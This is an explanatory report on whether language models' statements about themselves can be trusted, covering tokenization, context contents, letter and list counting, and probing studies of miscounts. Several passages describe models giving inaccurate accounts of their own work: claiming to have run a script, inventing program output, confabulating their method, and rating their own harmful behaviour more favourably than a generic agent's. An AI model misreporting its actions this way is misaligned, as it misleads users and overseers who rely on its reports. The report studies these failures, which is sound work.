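# How reliable are language models' statements about themselves? Counting, arithmetic and confabulation about their own context

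## What does a language model receive, and what can its statements about itself rest on?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small unit at a time by computing which unit is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People often ask a chatbot about itself, such as how long its last answer was, how it reached a figure or what instructions it was given. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call the answers self-reports, meaning statements by a model about its own nature, inner workings or behaviour. Here the term also covers statements about what the model received and how its developer set it up.

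Language models make many false statements about themselves, in the same fluent prose as everything else they write. They misstate the length of a paragraph they have just written, describe images that nobody sent and claim to have done things they did not do. Asking what information was available to the model when it produced a statement is more useful than calling these errors lies or carelessness. Answering that question requires a short account of how language models work.

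### From text to tokens and back

A language model receives text as a sequence of numbers, not letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word, a group of digits or a punctuation mark. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes how developers build such a vocabulary from frequencies. In the common method, byte-pair encoding, a program finds neighbouring units that often occur together in a large body of text, merges them into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. This keeps frequent words whole but leaves rare ones in pieces.

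Developers build tokenizers from different texts and with slightly different methods, so token boundaries differ from model to model. Roberts and his co-authors found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" is four tokens for Fuyu and nine for the early Llama models. For words drawn at random from an English dictionary database, they measured 0.35 to 0.45 words per token, well below the popular rule of about three quarters of a word. A token's number also doesn't indicate its spelling, which is why counting the letters in "strawberry" is harder for a model than it looks.

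The model turns each token's number into an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures something of the token's meaning, and adds information about the token's position. These lists then pass through a fixed stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes a new list from the previous layer's list, and can also use the previous layer's lists from earlier positions. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, or hidden states in many papers. After the last layer, the model produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. One run through the whole network is called a forward pass, and it yields one next token.

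A formula with one adjustable setting, the sampling temperature T, converts the scores into probabilities. A token i with score z_i gets the probability exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T). If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second at T = 1, about 7.4 times at T = 0.5, and about 1.6 times at T = 2. Software outside the network draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass. The model therefore receives its own words as input, just as it receives the user's. Only the tokens so far and the activations at their positions carry over to later passes.

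### What the context contains, and what it lacks

A language model's context is everything it can read when it produces the next token. For Claude, Anthropic's *Context windows* lists the system prompt, every message with its images and documents, the definitions of any tools, the results those tools return, and the output itself. The output includes the chain of thought, which is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. A tool call is a model's request to outside software, such as a code interpreter.

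The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's first message, usually where the user can't see them. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps put one at the start of every conversation, with up-to-date information about the company's models and products. An earlier version of the page also mentioned including the current date. Without such information, a model could not learn what day it is or which product came out last month, because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed once training ends.

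The context is an imperfect record of the conversation. With older Claude models, Anthropic's software strips the chain of thought from earlier turns before the next one begins, while newer models keep it by default. In long conversations, the server may replace the early part with a summary, and a chat app may drop the oldest messages. A user who asks why the model rejected some option an hour ago may therefore be asking about text that is no longer in the context, and the model will probably answer anyway.

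Other facts enter the context only if someone writes them there. Elapsed time is the clearest example. Positional information gives the order of tokens but not the time between them, as *ChronoState* (2026) points out. No forward pass runs while the user is away, which *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes as temporal isolation. If the text is the same, the model receives the same input after ten seconds as after ten days. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) added a timestamp to every message to test whether models take elapsed time into account.

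Without such help, models rely on what people have written about durations. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models from four families how long they would need for tasks from a set of 68. Their estimates were four to seven times too long, typically minutes for work that took seconds. Minutes would be about right for a person, and the models had no clock to help them correct their estimates.

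Among Anthropic's models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 receive a running count of the space left in their context. The system prompt gives the total, and an update follows each tool call. Anthropic's other models have to estimate. A model also receives no information about the load on the company's servers or a failed upload until a program writes a message about it. The weights are not part of what the model reads either, although every forward pass uses them.

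### Five claims from one chat

Take an invented chat. A hotel uses a model called Heron 4 to draft letters. The hotel's system prompt asks for British spelling and a signature from the front desk, and the model has no tools. A clerk pastes in a guest's complaint and asks for a reply of 120 words that states the total refund, 268 plus 157 euros. The model writes 134 words and gives the right total, 425. The clerk then asks some questions about the work, and the answers contain five claims:

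1. The reply is 120 words long.
2. The model added the units first, carried the one, and went on to the tens and the hundreds.
3. Its system prompt asks for British spelling and a signature from the front desk.
4. It is Heron 3.
5. It ran a short script to check the total.

Such claims can draw on text in the context, on patterns learned in training, or on activations. These sources overlap. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that every computation in a model runs over its hidden states, so in a trivial sense every sentence comes from the activations. A model that labels a film review as positive also relies on its activations, and nobody calls that self-knowledge. Activations matter as a separate source only when the report depends on something in them that the input alone does not supply. The paper calls this condition privileged access, meaning that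 an outside observer with the same text would lack the knowledge. To identify the source of each of the five claims, we can therefore ask what would have to change for the claim to change.

A system prompt is easy for a model to report because the instructions are in its context word for word, and it only has to repeat them. If the hotel had asked for American spelling, the model's claim would have changed to match. If the hotel had written no system prompt, a description of one could have come only from training. The clerk doesn't see the system prompt, and so could not tell whether a description came from a prompt or from training. Published prompts are only a limited help, because Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model and uses other versions in many chats.

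The claim about the script can also be checked against the context. A tool call leaves a request and a result there, and this chat contains neither. The training data, however, includes a great deal of writing by people who ran a script and then mentioned it. Comșa and Shanahan recorded a clearer example. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The account included the claim that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They argue that the model was most likely imitating human accounts of writing.

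The letter's word count can be worked out from the context, but it isn't stated there, and tokens do not line up with words. The model could have numbered the words in a chain of thought. Its activations may also contain some measure of length. But the most likely source of "120" is the clerk's request, because a letter that follows a request for 120 words is usually described as 120 words long. If the clerk had asked for 150 words and received the same letter, the model would probably have claimed it was 150.

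The context contains even less evidence of how the model did the sum. It includes only the two amounts and the total, so whatever method produced 425 existed only in the activations. Schoolbooks in the training data describe column addition over and over, so the model could say it used that method whatever its layers had actually done. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions calculation as one of the internal processes that models can describe wrongly. Written working would help somewhat, since the model could then quote the steps.

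Any version name the model gives comes from its training, because the hotel's system prompt does not name the model and the weights contain no label that a forward pass could look up. When the developer gathered the data for Heron 4, people were writing about Heron 3, so Heron 4 may call itself Heron 3.

### Why training fills the gaps

A model's activations contain a complete trace of its computation, but they contribute little to its statements about itself. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) explains that a model never observes facts about its own computation in ordinary training, so it never learns to put them into words. For example, some models divide each layer into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for every token. A model could be asked which expert ranked highest in layer 17 for a given word. In one of the models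 that Geiping discusses, each layer has 256 experts, so a blind guess would be right once in 256 times. When Geiping trained models on questions of this kind, with answers taken from the actual computation, they learned to report the router's choices using information that was already in their activations.

Training does give models a general picture of what AI assistants are like, and Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how far models rely on it. They ran nine behavioural tests on nine models, three of them both with and without extra reasoning. One test measured how often a model gives up a correct answer in each subject when the user pushes back. Each model then predicted its own rates. The predictions barely tracked the behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be perfect and 0 means no relation. Showing the models the exact test questions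 raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking them to predict the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves matched a given model's behaviour better still, at 0.35.

The wording "you" had one consistent effect: models described themselves more favourably. On harmful behaviour, they put their own rate 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for a generic agent. These were forecasts of behaviour, and the context usually contains no answer to copy for those, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a model can quote its own system prompt. They do suggest that models give flattering answers about themselves when they have nothing to quote.

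### Hallucination, confabulation and grounding

Hallucination is the usual word for fluent output that is false or that the input does not support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the common definition as "plausible yet nonfactual content" and contrasts it with the medical one, a sensory experience without a stimulus. Researchers use the term loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said researchers should keep hallucination apart from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work.

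"Confabulation" has several meanings. In medicine, it refers to false stories with which patients fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. Some researchers want it to replace "hallucination". Kim and colleagues use it only for a confident error that persists however one rephrases the question or adjusts the sampling. Their definition can include a wrong date for a battle, but it excludes a wrong word count that disappears on rephrasing. In this report, a confabulation is a hallucinated self-report, a plausible account that the model produced without access to the fact it claims to report. Examples are the script in the hotel chat and the story about carrying the one. The second is a confabulation even if the layers happened to do something similar, because the model did not base the story on what they did.

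So a statement can be true without being informed. Lindsey calls a self-report accurate if it is correct, and grounded if it depends causally on the fact it describes, so that a different fact would have led to a different report. His example is a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model", the transformer being the network design behind most current systems. The statement is accurate, but the model makes it because training taught it to, without inspecting its own architecture. A network of another design trained on the same examples would produce the same sentence, and it would be false. The original statement is hardly a confabulation, since the developer knew the fact and passed it on through training, but it is no evidence that the model can examine itself. The same would hold for Heron 4 if its developer had trained it to give the right name.

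Grounding does not guarantee accuracy either. If a model's estimates of length rise with the real length but are always a third too low, they are grounded but wrong.

A single correct answer also does not establish grounding. A model does not receive its sampling temperature as input, but the temperature affects how predictable its text is. Comșa and Shanahan told Gemini 1.0 Pro that it had a temperature setting and asked whether the value was high or low. At a low value, the model answered correctly and cited the consistency of its recent responses, but a model that always answered "low" would also have been right. At a high value, it did not answer accurately. When a model's answer does follow the setting, the information comes from the text the model has already written. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal form of introspection, but Lindsey does not, because anyone reading the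 same text could draw the same inference.

To test whether a report is grounded, researchers have to change the fact it describes and see whether the report changes too. They can change a fact in the context by editing the text, but to change one in the activations they have to intervene inside the network. Lindsey, for example, added the activation pattern for a chosen concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

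## Why do models miscount letters and words?

In 2024, "How many r's are there in strawberry?" became well known as a question that chatbots often got wrong. Many answered two instead of three. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) turned the question into a test with 500 random English words. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to count the r's in each of 7,790 words. It got 1,188 wrong, about 15%.

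By late 2025, the leading models correctly answered the original question of how many r's are in "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reproduces screenshots from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still fail on close variants, such as "strawberry" misspelled with an extra r. These examples are hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. The paper also offers screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. A model that has memorised "three" will give the same answer when the word has an extra r, so a correct answer to the original question is no longer much evidence that a model can count letters.

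### Three tokens, three r's

The usual explanation starts with the tokenizer. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry" but does not name a tokenizer. The split fits GPT-4o's tokenizer, which Conde and colleagues report cuts the word into three tokens, the last two being "raw" and "berry". They print the first as "str", which must be a slip, because the pieces would then spell "strrawberry". When a space comes before "strawberry", as in running text, GPT-4o's tokenizer turns the word into a single token, number 101830.

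The three pieces contain 0, 1 and 2 r's. To answer at once, the model must have learned these counts in training, since it can't read them from the token numbers, and it must add them up within the layers of one forward pass. GPT-4o has about 200,000 tokens, and a user may ask about any of 26 letters, so there are more than five million possible counts. The model doesn't need to store them all. If it has learned that "berry" is spelled b-e-r-r-y, it could work out the count of any letter from the spelling, but this adds another step to the same pass. With the single token, the model needs the total for token number 101830.

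Spelling the word out first makes the task easier because the model no longer has to recall the letters and count them in the same pass. It still needs to have learned the spelling, but to write "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y" it only has to recall one letter at a time. The letters are then in the context as ten separate tokens, and the three r's are three copies of the same token. The model can even write a running number next to each r.

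Spelling the word out doesn't always work. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* includes an answer in which an ordinary model spelled the word correctly, wrote that it could see one R, and then concluded that there were two. The paper attributes the error to a mixture of tokenization and badly learned reasoning patterns. This is a single transcript, but it shows that a model can have all the letters in its context and still give the familiar wrong answer.

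### How a model learns to spell

People rarely write down which letters a word contains, because their readers can see them. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) compares spelling to common-sense facts that people don't bother to state. A model trained on ordinary text has to infer how its tokens are spelled from scattered hints.

To study this learning under controlled conditions, the researchers trained small models from scratch on 19 artificial tasks. Seven involved whole words, such as reversing their order, and twelve involved letters. One letter task was to remove a given letter, so "Strawberries are red and sweet." without its r's becomes "Stawbeies ae ed and sweet." None of the tasks involved counting. The actual training sentences consisted of 16 meaningless words, each a single token made of four, six or eight random characters. Single letters were also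 tokens, which the models used to write out words that a task had altered. The models could learn which characters a token contained only by comparing many inputs with their outputs.

Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed close to zero for a long time, then rose abruptly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the tokens were longer. With 8,192 tokens of four characters each, a model with 10 million parameters (adjustable weights) still showed no rise after 750,000 training steps. The rise came after 180,000 steps in a model with 45 million parameters and after 81,000 in one with 150 million. Cosma and colleagues then added a small module that let the model read the characters inside each token, and the smallest model needed only 77,000 steps. Since the rest of the model was unchanged, this is good evidence that the lack of access to letters caused the delay. Real text made learning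 harder. On Wikipedia sentences split by the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenizers, the small model without the module never learned which characters its tokens contained.

The paper explains the sudden rise with a model from percolation theory, which studies how networks become connected. As random links form in a network, they first create many small clusters, and beyond a certain density most of these merge into one. In the paper's network, each link joins a token to a character and stands for one learned fact, such as that a certain token contains an r. Once enough links exist to connect the network, the language model can suddenly apply what it has learned to tokens in general.

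In this account, the threshold grows with the number of characters per token and with the square root of the vocabulary size. When the researchers rescaled their training curves accordingly, the sudden rises lined up. Their results for larger models also fit the prediction that doubling the vocabulary to 16,384 should delay the rise by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. The measured factors were 1.44 for the 45-million-parameter model and 1.36 for the 150-million-parameter model. Predicting the timing doesn't prove that such links form inside the network, which nobody observed directly, and all of these models were tiny by current standards.

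Changing only the tokenizer can also help. In *StochasTok*, Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026) varied how text was split during training, so the same text could reach the model as different sequences of tokens. According to the paper, models trained this way pick up details of spelling that standard training leaves out.

A model that has learned which letters a word contains may still not use that knowledge when it counts them. Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several thousand words, each labeled with its number of r's. On new words, its error rate fell from 15% to under 1% for r, and from 11.8% to 1.6% for m, although the examples had given no counts of m. The model must already have had much of the information it needed about m, and the extra training apparently taught it to use that information. For the letter a, however, the error rate fell only from 13.0% to 12.6%, and the paper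 has no explanation for this. Other researchers have found correct counts inside models that gave wrong answers.

### What tokenization explains

If tokenization were the main source of difficulty, the way a word is split into tokens should predict whether a model gets it wrong. Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested this in *CharBench* with seven models of the GPT-4o generation or older, on 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. They asked the models how many times a letter occurs, how many different letters a string contains, and where a letter first and last occurs. They then correlated accuracy with properties of the word and its tokens. A negative correlation means that the models did worse as the property increased.

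| | Count one letter | Count different letters | Find first position | Find last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of seven models | 77% | 48% | 44% | 32% |
| Accuracy of GPT-4o | 89% | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| Correlation with word length | −0.21 | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Correlation with the true answer | −0.31 | −0.23 | −0.31 | 0.07 |
| Correlation with number of tokens | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
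| Correlation with length of the token that contains the letter | not applicable | not applicable | −0.23 | −0.15 |

The strawberry question belongs to the easiest of the four tasks. In that task, accuracy was almost unrelated to the number of tokens and depended more on the true count. The more often a letter occurred, the more often the models got the count wrong, and they tended to undercount. Answering "two" for the three r's in "strawberry" fits this pattern. Longer words were also harder, especially when the models had to count how many different letters a word contains, which requires checking the whole word.

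These results don't rule out tokenization as a cause, though. All seven models used byte-pair encoding, so Uzan and Pinter compared words split into tokens in different ways, but had no model that reads letters directly. If a model has to recall which letters its tokens contain anyway, it may hardly matter whether a word is one long token or three short ones. Cosma and colleagues did compare models with and without access to letters, and found a large difference. Tokenization therefore helps explain why models find it hard to count letters, but the number of tokens in a word is a poor predictor of whether they will miscount it.

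It is a better guide to mistakes about position. For GPT-4o, the length of the token containing the letter correlated more strongly with accuracy than any other property, at about −0.25 for both the first and the last occurrence. A longer token hides the order of more letters, which the model has to have learned. The pattern is weaker across all seven models, partly because of lucky guesses. Models tended to place the last occurrence too far towards the end of the word, and some of the weaker ones did well mainly on words where it was near the end.

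### How far can a model count in one forward pass?

When a word is already spelled out, the model only has to count the letters. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied how well a transformer can count without writing anything down. In their basic task, the model has to count how many times the last token of a sequence occurs in that sequence. For a a b b a c c d a, the answer is 4.

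The simplest method reserves one place in the embedding for each token in the vocabulary. With four tokens, a would be (1, 0, 0, 0), b would be (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The nine embeddings in the example add up to (4, 2, 2, 1), and the first number is the count of a. The count is exact as long as an embedding has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has tokens. But real vocabularies have many more tokens than an embedding has numbers, so the embeddings have to overlap, and each b adds a little to the count of a. If the vocabulary has at least twice as many tokens as an embedding has numbers, the method's error on some sequences of length n is at least of the order of √n.

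A second method uses attention, the mechanism that lets one position draw on earlier ones. Attention distributes a total weight of 1 over the positions. If the last token attends only to copies of itself, and there are c of them, each gets a weight of 1/c, which the network must convert back into c. This is easy for small counts, since 4 and 5 copies give weights of 0.25 and 0.20. It is harder for large counts, since 100 and 101 copies give 0.0100 and 0.0099. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the part of the network that does the conversion must grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, but its size is fixed in a finished model.

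A cleverer network might use some other method, so the paper also proves a more general limit. It applies to any transformer whose embeddings and weights stay within fixed bounds. For some sequence of N + 1 tokens, the error is at least

N/2 − (H · K₁ · K₂)^L · R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

Here m is the size of the vocabulary, d the length of an embedding, L the number of layers and H the number of attention units in each layer. R is the largest size an embedding can have. K₁ and K₂ limit how much a layer can magnify a difference between two inputs.

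The proof uses two sequences that both end in token A. In one, N copies of A come before it, and in the other, N copies of token B, so the correct counts of A differ by N. A and B are chosen to have nearly the same embedding, and such a pair must exist when a large vocabulary is packed into short embeddings. A network that can magnify differences only by a limited amount will give nearly the same answer for both sequences, so at least one answer will be wrong by about N/2.

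For short lists, however, the formula is of little use. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, m^(1/d) − 1 is about 0.003, so the second term is more than 300 times as large as R, even before the layers magnify it. For moderate values of N, the lower bound on the error is then minus several hundred, which rules out nothing because an error can't be negative. The theorem can't explain why a model miscounts a ten-letter word, though it does show that no fixed model of this kind can count lists of every length in a single pass.

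Yehudai and colleagues also tested four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters on lists of 5 to 30 numbers, and made them answer immediately. All four models' errors increased with list length. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 did much better than Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, which the researchers attributed to training on code, mathematics and logic exercises. Each list contained at most eight different numbers, so training probably mattered more here than how crowded the models' embeddings were.

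All these limits apply to a single forward pass. A chain of thought loosens them because each token the model writes starts a new pass, and any total it has written stays in the context. If the model goes through the list above and writes "a 1, a 2, b, b, a 3", each pass has to add at most one to the total. Theoretical work that the paper cites confirms that transformers can compute much more with a chain of thought than without one.

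The model must still keep its place in the list, and Gemma 2 often failed to. Even when it could reason in writing, its errors still grew with the length of the list. It lost track of positions and counted items that weren't in the list. At other times it wrote a short program, which it couldn't run, and invented the output.

### Where exact counting breaks down in 2026

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested counting without spelling. They gave 205 models, without tools, a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were. They began with one item and lengthened the row step by step. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

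Among models current in the summer of 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 92, GPT-5.6 Sol to 96, Claude Opus 5 to 179, Claude Fable 5 to 317 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to 352. Repeated tests of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, so small gaps between these figures mean little. Unexpectedly, some older models counted higher than newer ones, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reaching 320 and GPT-5.4 reaching 208. How far a model can count also depends on the symbols. One frontier model could count up to 89 a's separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs.

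Accuracy drops abruptly, typically from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch about a tenth of the capacity. Beyond that point, many wrong answers are round numbers, and others are off by exactly 100. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors. When Dai and Fan asked it for only the last digit of the count, that digit stayed correct to the end of the test. The model had apparently kept the tens and units but dropped a hundred.

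Written reasoning helped less than the theory would suggest. Among 77 models that can run with or without it, the median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning. An output limit partly explains this for some models. Sixteen had reached the limit, and quadrupling it raised their capacity by a median of 12 items.

Another explanation, from Dai and Fan, is that a chain of thought can keep a running total only if the model can link each number it writes to a place in the text. In a row of identical a's, nothing distinguishes the 40th from the 41st. The letters in "strawberry" vary and there are only ten of them, so spelling the word out can help even where long reasoning about a row of a's does not.

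The words of a paragraph also vary, and most tokenizers mark the start of a word by including the space before it in the token. The main difficulty in counting words is therefore keeping a running total, which also affects whether a model can keep to a requested length. Variety does not make it easier to answer without reasoning first. When six open models had to count one kind of item among others this way, they were right only 10 to 48% of the time, at counts they handled well in a row of identical items.

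For exact counts, Yehudai and colleagues recommend outside tools such as a code interpreter. A program counts accurately, but the model still has to pass it the right text. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy rows of identical items into a tool call, with no counting involved. Both copied rows of up to a few hundred items perfectly but made mistakes on longer ones.

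## When a model states a wrong count, does it hold the right one internally?

A model that reports two r's in "strawberry" may never have computed the correct count, or it may have computed it in its middle layers and lost it before answering. Both failures produce the same wrong answer. A better prompt or a little training might be enough to fix the second, but rephrasing the question can't fix the first, because the model has no correct count to report.

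Three papers from 2026 examine what happens inside open models, whose weights anyone can download, when the models miscount. All three conclude that the right count was usually present inside the model. How well the evidence supports this conclusion depends on each paper's methods.

### Probes, the logit lens and ablation

The most common tool is the linear probe. Researchers run a model on many inputs with known counts, save the activations at one layer and position, and fit a formula that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results and a constant. If one activation were 0.5 for lists of three items, 0.6 for four and 0.7 for five, the probe could get the count by multiplying that activation by ten and subtracting two. A real probe combines thousands of activations and can easily fit chance patterns, so researchers test it on inputs they left out of the fitting. They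 report how often it finds the right count, or a score called R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the count, but not that the model uses it. The logit lens comes closer to how the model itself uses its activations, because it applies the model's own final conversion into token scores to an earlier layer. The result shows which token would score highest if the network stopped there. This can mislead, because an earlier layer may hold information in a form that the final conversion can't decode.

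Ablation changes part of the model's computation to test whether the answer changes. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the activations they received. To ablate a block, researchers replace its output with zeros or an average. They can also remove only the combinations of activations that vary with the count, and remove random combinations as a control. In a related method, activation patching, they copy activations from one run of the model into another.

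### Letter counts

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 2 to 9 billion parameters on the strawberry type of question. It used 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", split equally among correct answers of 1, 2 and 3, and took the most likely next token as the model's answer. Accuracy was close to 33%, the level of blind guessing. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1" whatever the word was, and Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers. These answers were not grounded, since they hardly depended on the word.

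Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe on the model's activations for each letter and tested it on new words. At the last token of the word, the probes found the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In Qwen 2.5 3B, probe accuracy fell below 80% at the last token of the prompt. The model produces its answer from that position, so some of the information is lost before it answers. The researchers call this loss moderate, which leaves much of the gap between the probes' accuracy and the model's unexplained.

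Datta and colleagues attribute the rest to the last layers. They applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the models got wrong, and tracked the gap in probability between the wrong answer and the right one. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, and the last layer's attention and MLP widened it by another 9 and 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last layer's MLP added about 7.5 points, nearly all of the effect. They describe these components as suppressing the right answer. But the models got all of these prompts wrong, so the gap had to open somewhere, and it can also widen when a layer raises the probability of the wrong answer without lowering that of the right one.

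Activation patching gave some independent support. The researchers ran pairs of prompts, such as one about the a's in "apple" and one about the a's in "ada". They copied activations from the first run into the second and measured how far this restored the first answer. Most attention units had little effect, but one in Qwen's last layer consistently moved the result 10 to 15% in the wrong direction.

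A common check on probes is to train them on random labels for the same words. If a probe can learn those too, it is memorising. Datta and colleagues skipped this check because they tested their probe on words it never saw in training, which it can't have memorised. This reasoning deals well with memorisation but doesn't rule out indirect clues. Long words contain more of most letters, so a probe could gain some accuracy from length alone, though probably not enough to reach 80%.

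### Ten apples

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested models on a counting task that required no knowledge of spelling. The prompt contained the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and the models had to say how often it appeared. Each "apple" was a single token. The Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters answered correctly. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered "8", and Llama 3.2 3B answered "14".

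Llama 1B gave the same answer, "8", at every length tested from 8 to 15 apples. When commas separated the words, Llama 3B and Qwen 1.5B counted correctly, but Llama 1B still did not. Llama 1B did count correctly when given ten 1s or ten 0s instead of ten words, but it answered "9" for ten 7s.

A probe predicted the number of apples with an R² above 0.99 from the first layer of Llama 1B onwards, including the layers where the wrong answer formed. The logit lens showed non-numerical tokens up to layer 12 of 16. In layer 14, the leading candidate changed from "12" before the MLP to "8" after it. It stayed "8" to the end, with "10" still among the top five. In all three failing models, the MLP that determined the wrong answer lay at 85 to 93% of the network's depth. Venkatesh concludes that this MLP overwrites a correctly stored count.

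Some of the paper's results fit this conclusion badly. In Llama 1B, the logit lens showed "12" as the leading candidate going into the block for every count tested from seven to fifteen apples, so the candidate did not follow the count. Ablating the block didn't bring out the right answer either. The model still said "8" for 9, 10 or 11 apples, said "16" for 12 or 15, and said "7" for 8, the only count it had previously gotten right. The block clearly influences the wrong answer, but these results don't show that it suppresses a right one.

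There is better evidence from Llama 3B. Venkatesh replaced the output of the model's layer 26 MLP with its average output on lists of ten different words. For 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples, the model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14. These answers follow the true number closely, so the model did have a usable estimate of the count.

The near-perfect probe scores may reflect the position of the last token rather than a count. Venkatesh trained the probe on 13 prompts that differed only in the number of apples, from 3 to 15, so each extra apple moved the last token one position later. Because models receive position information anyway, a probe that used only the last token's position would have scored just as well, even if the model had counted nothing. Putting varying amounts of unrelated text before the list would separate position from count.

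Another result suggests that length plays a part. Qwen 2.5 3B counted ten apples correctly but still answered "10" when a banana replaced one of them, as it would if it judged the row by its length. The words still had some effect, since it answered "0" for a row of ten bananas.

### Lists of different words

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven larger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt showed a list in brackets and asked for only the number of items. The researchers made 20 lists of each length from 3 to 15 for each of five kinds of item: common English words, rare English words, words from one foreign language, words from several languages, and random strings of letters and digits. Every model received the same 1,300 prompts.

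The models made different mistakes. Qwen 2.5 32B counted lists of ten common words correctly every time but got only 5% of the lists of eleven right, usually answering "12". It got none of the lists of fifteen right and tended to answer "14". Gemma 2 27B and two other Qwen-based models also did worse on odd lengths. Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were nearly always too low, and OLMo 2 32B favoured a few mid-range numbers, especially 11. Models from the same family don't always share an error pattern, since the smaller Gemma 2 9B didn't favour even numbers as Gemma 2 27B did.

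Every model counted random strings more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens per item. Splitting items into more tokens did not make the lists harder, which agrees with what Uzan and Pinter found for letters. But random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may help a model keep track of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization.

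Ait Hou and colleagues trained probes on 520 lists of common words to predict the true count from the last layer's activations at the position where the model gives its answer. They trained a second set to predict the number the model was about to state.

| Model | Correct answers | True count found by probe when the answer was wrong | Stated count found by probe when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
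| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 95% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39% | 90% | 67% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 40% | 93% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 96% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 89% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 85% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% | 86% | 44% |

Probes trained on shuffled counts were right about 7% of the time, so the method alone doesn't produce high scores. Always guessing the most frequent true count among a model's errors would have been right in 11 to 26% of cases. The last column of the table shows that the true count was easier to read than the wrong number the model was about to give. This makes it less likely that the probes got the true count by detecting the coming answer, which is often close to it. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), on models that count objects in images, trains the same two kinds of probe and a third that predicts whether the answer is wrong.

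None of these controls accounts for position. In the example lists, every common word is a single token, so the answer comes six positions later for eleven words than for five. In one example, eleven random strings took 49 tokens. Training a probe on common words and testing it on random strings would therefore show whether it detects the number of items or the number of tokens. Ait Hou and colleagues describe such a transfer test in their methods but give no figure for it in their results section.

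The count isn't stored as one quantity that grows with the list. When a probe was trained on lists of 3 to 10 words, its answers averaged about 9.9 at every longer length and were never right. When only a single length between 11 and 14 was left out of the training, the probe identified that length correctly more than 70% of the time.

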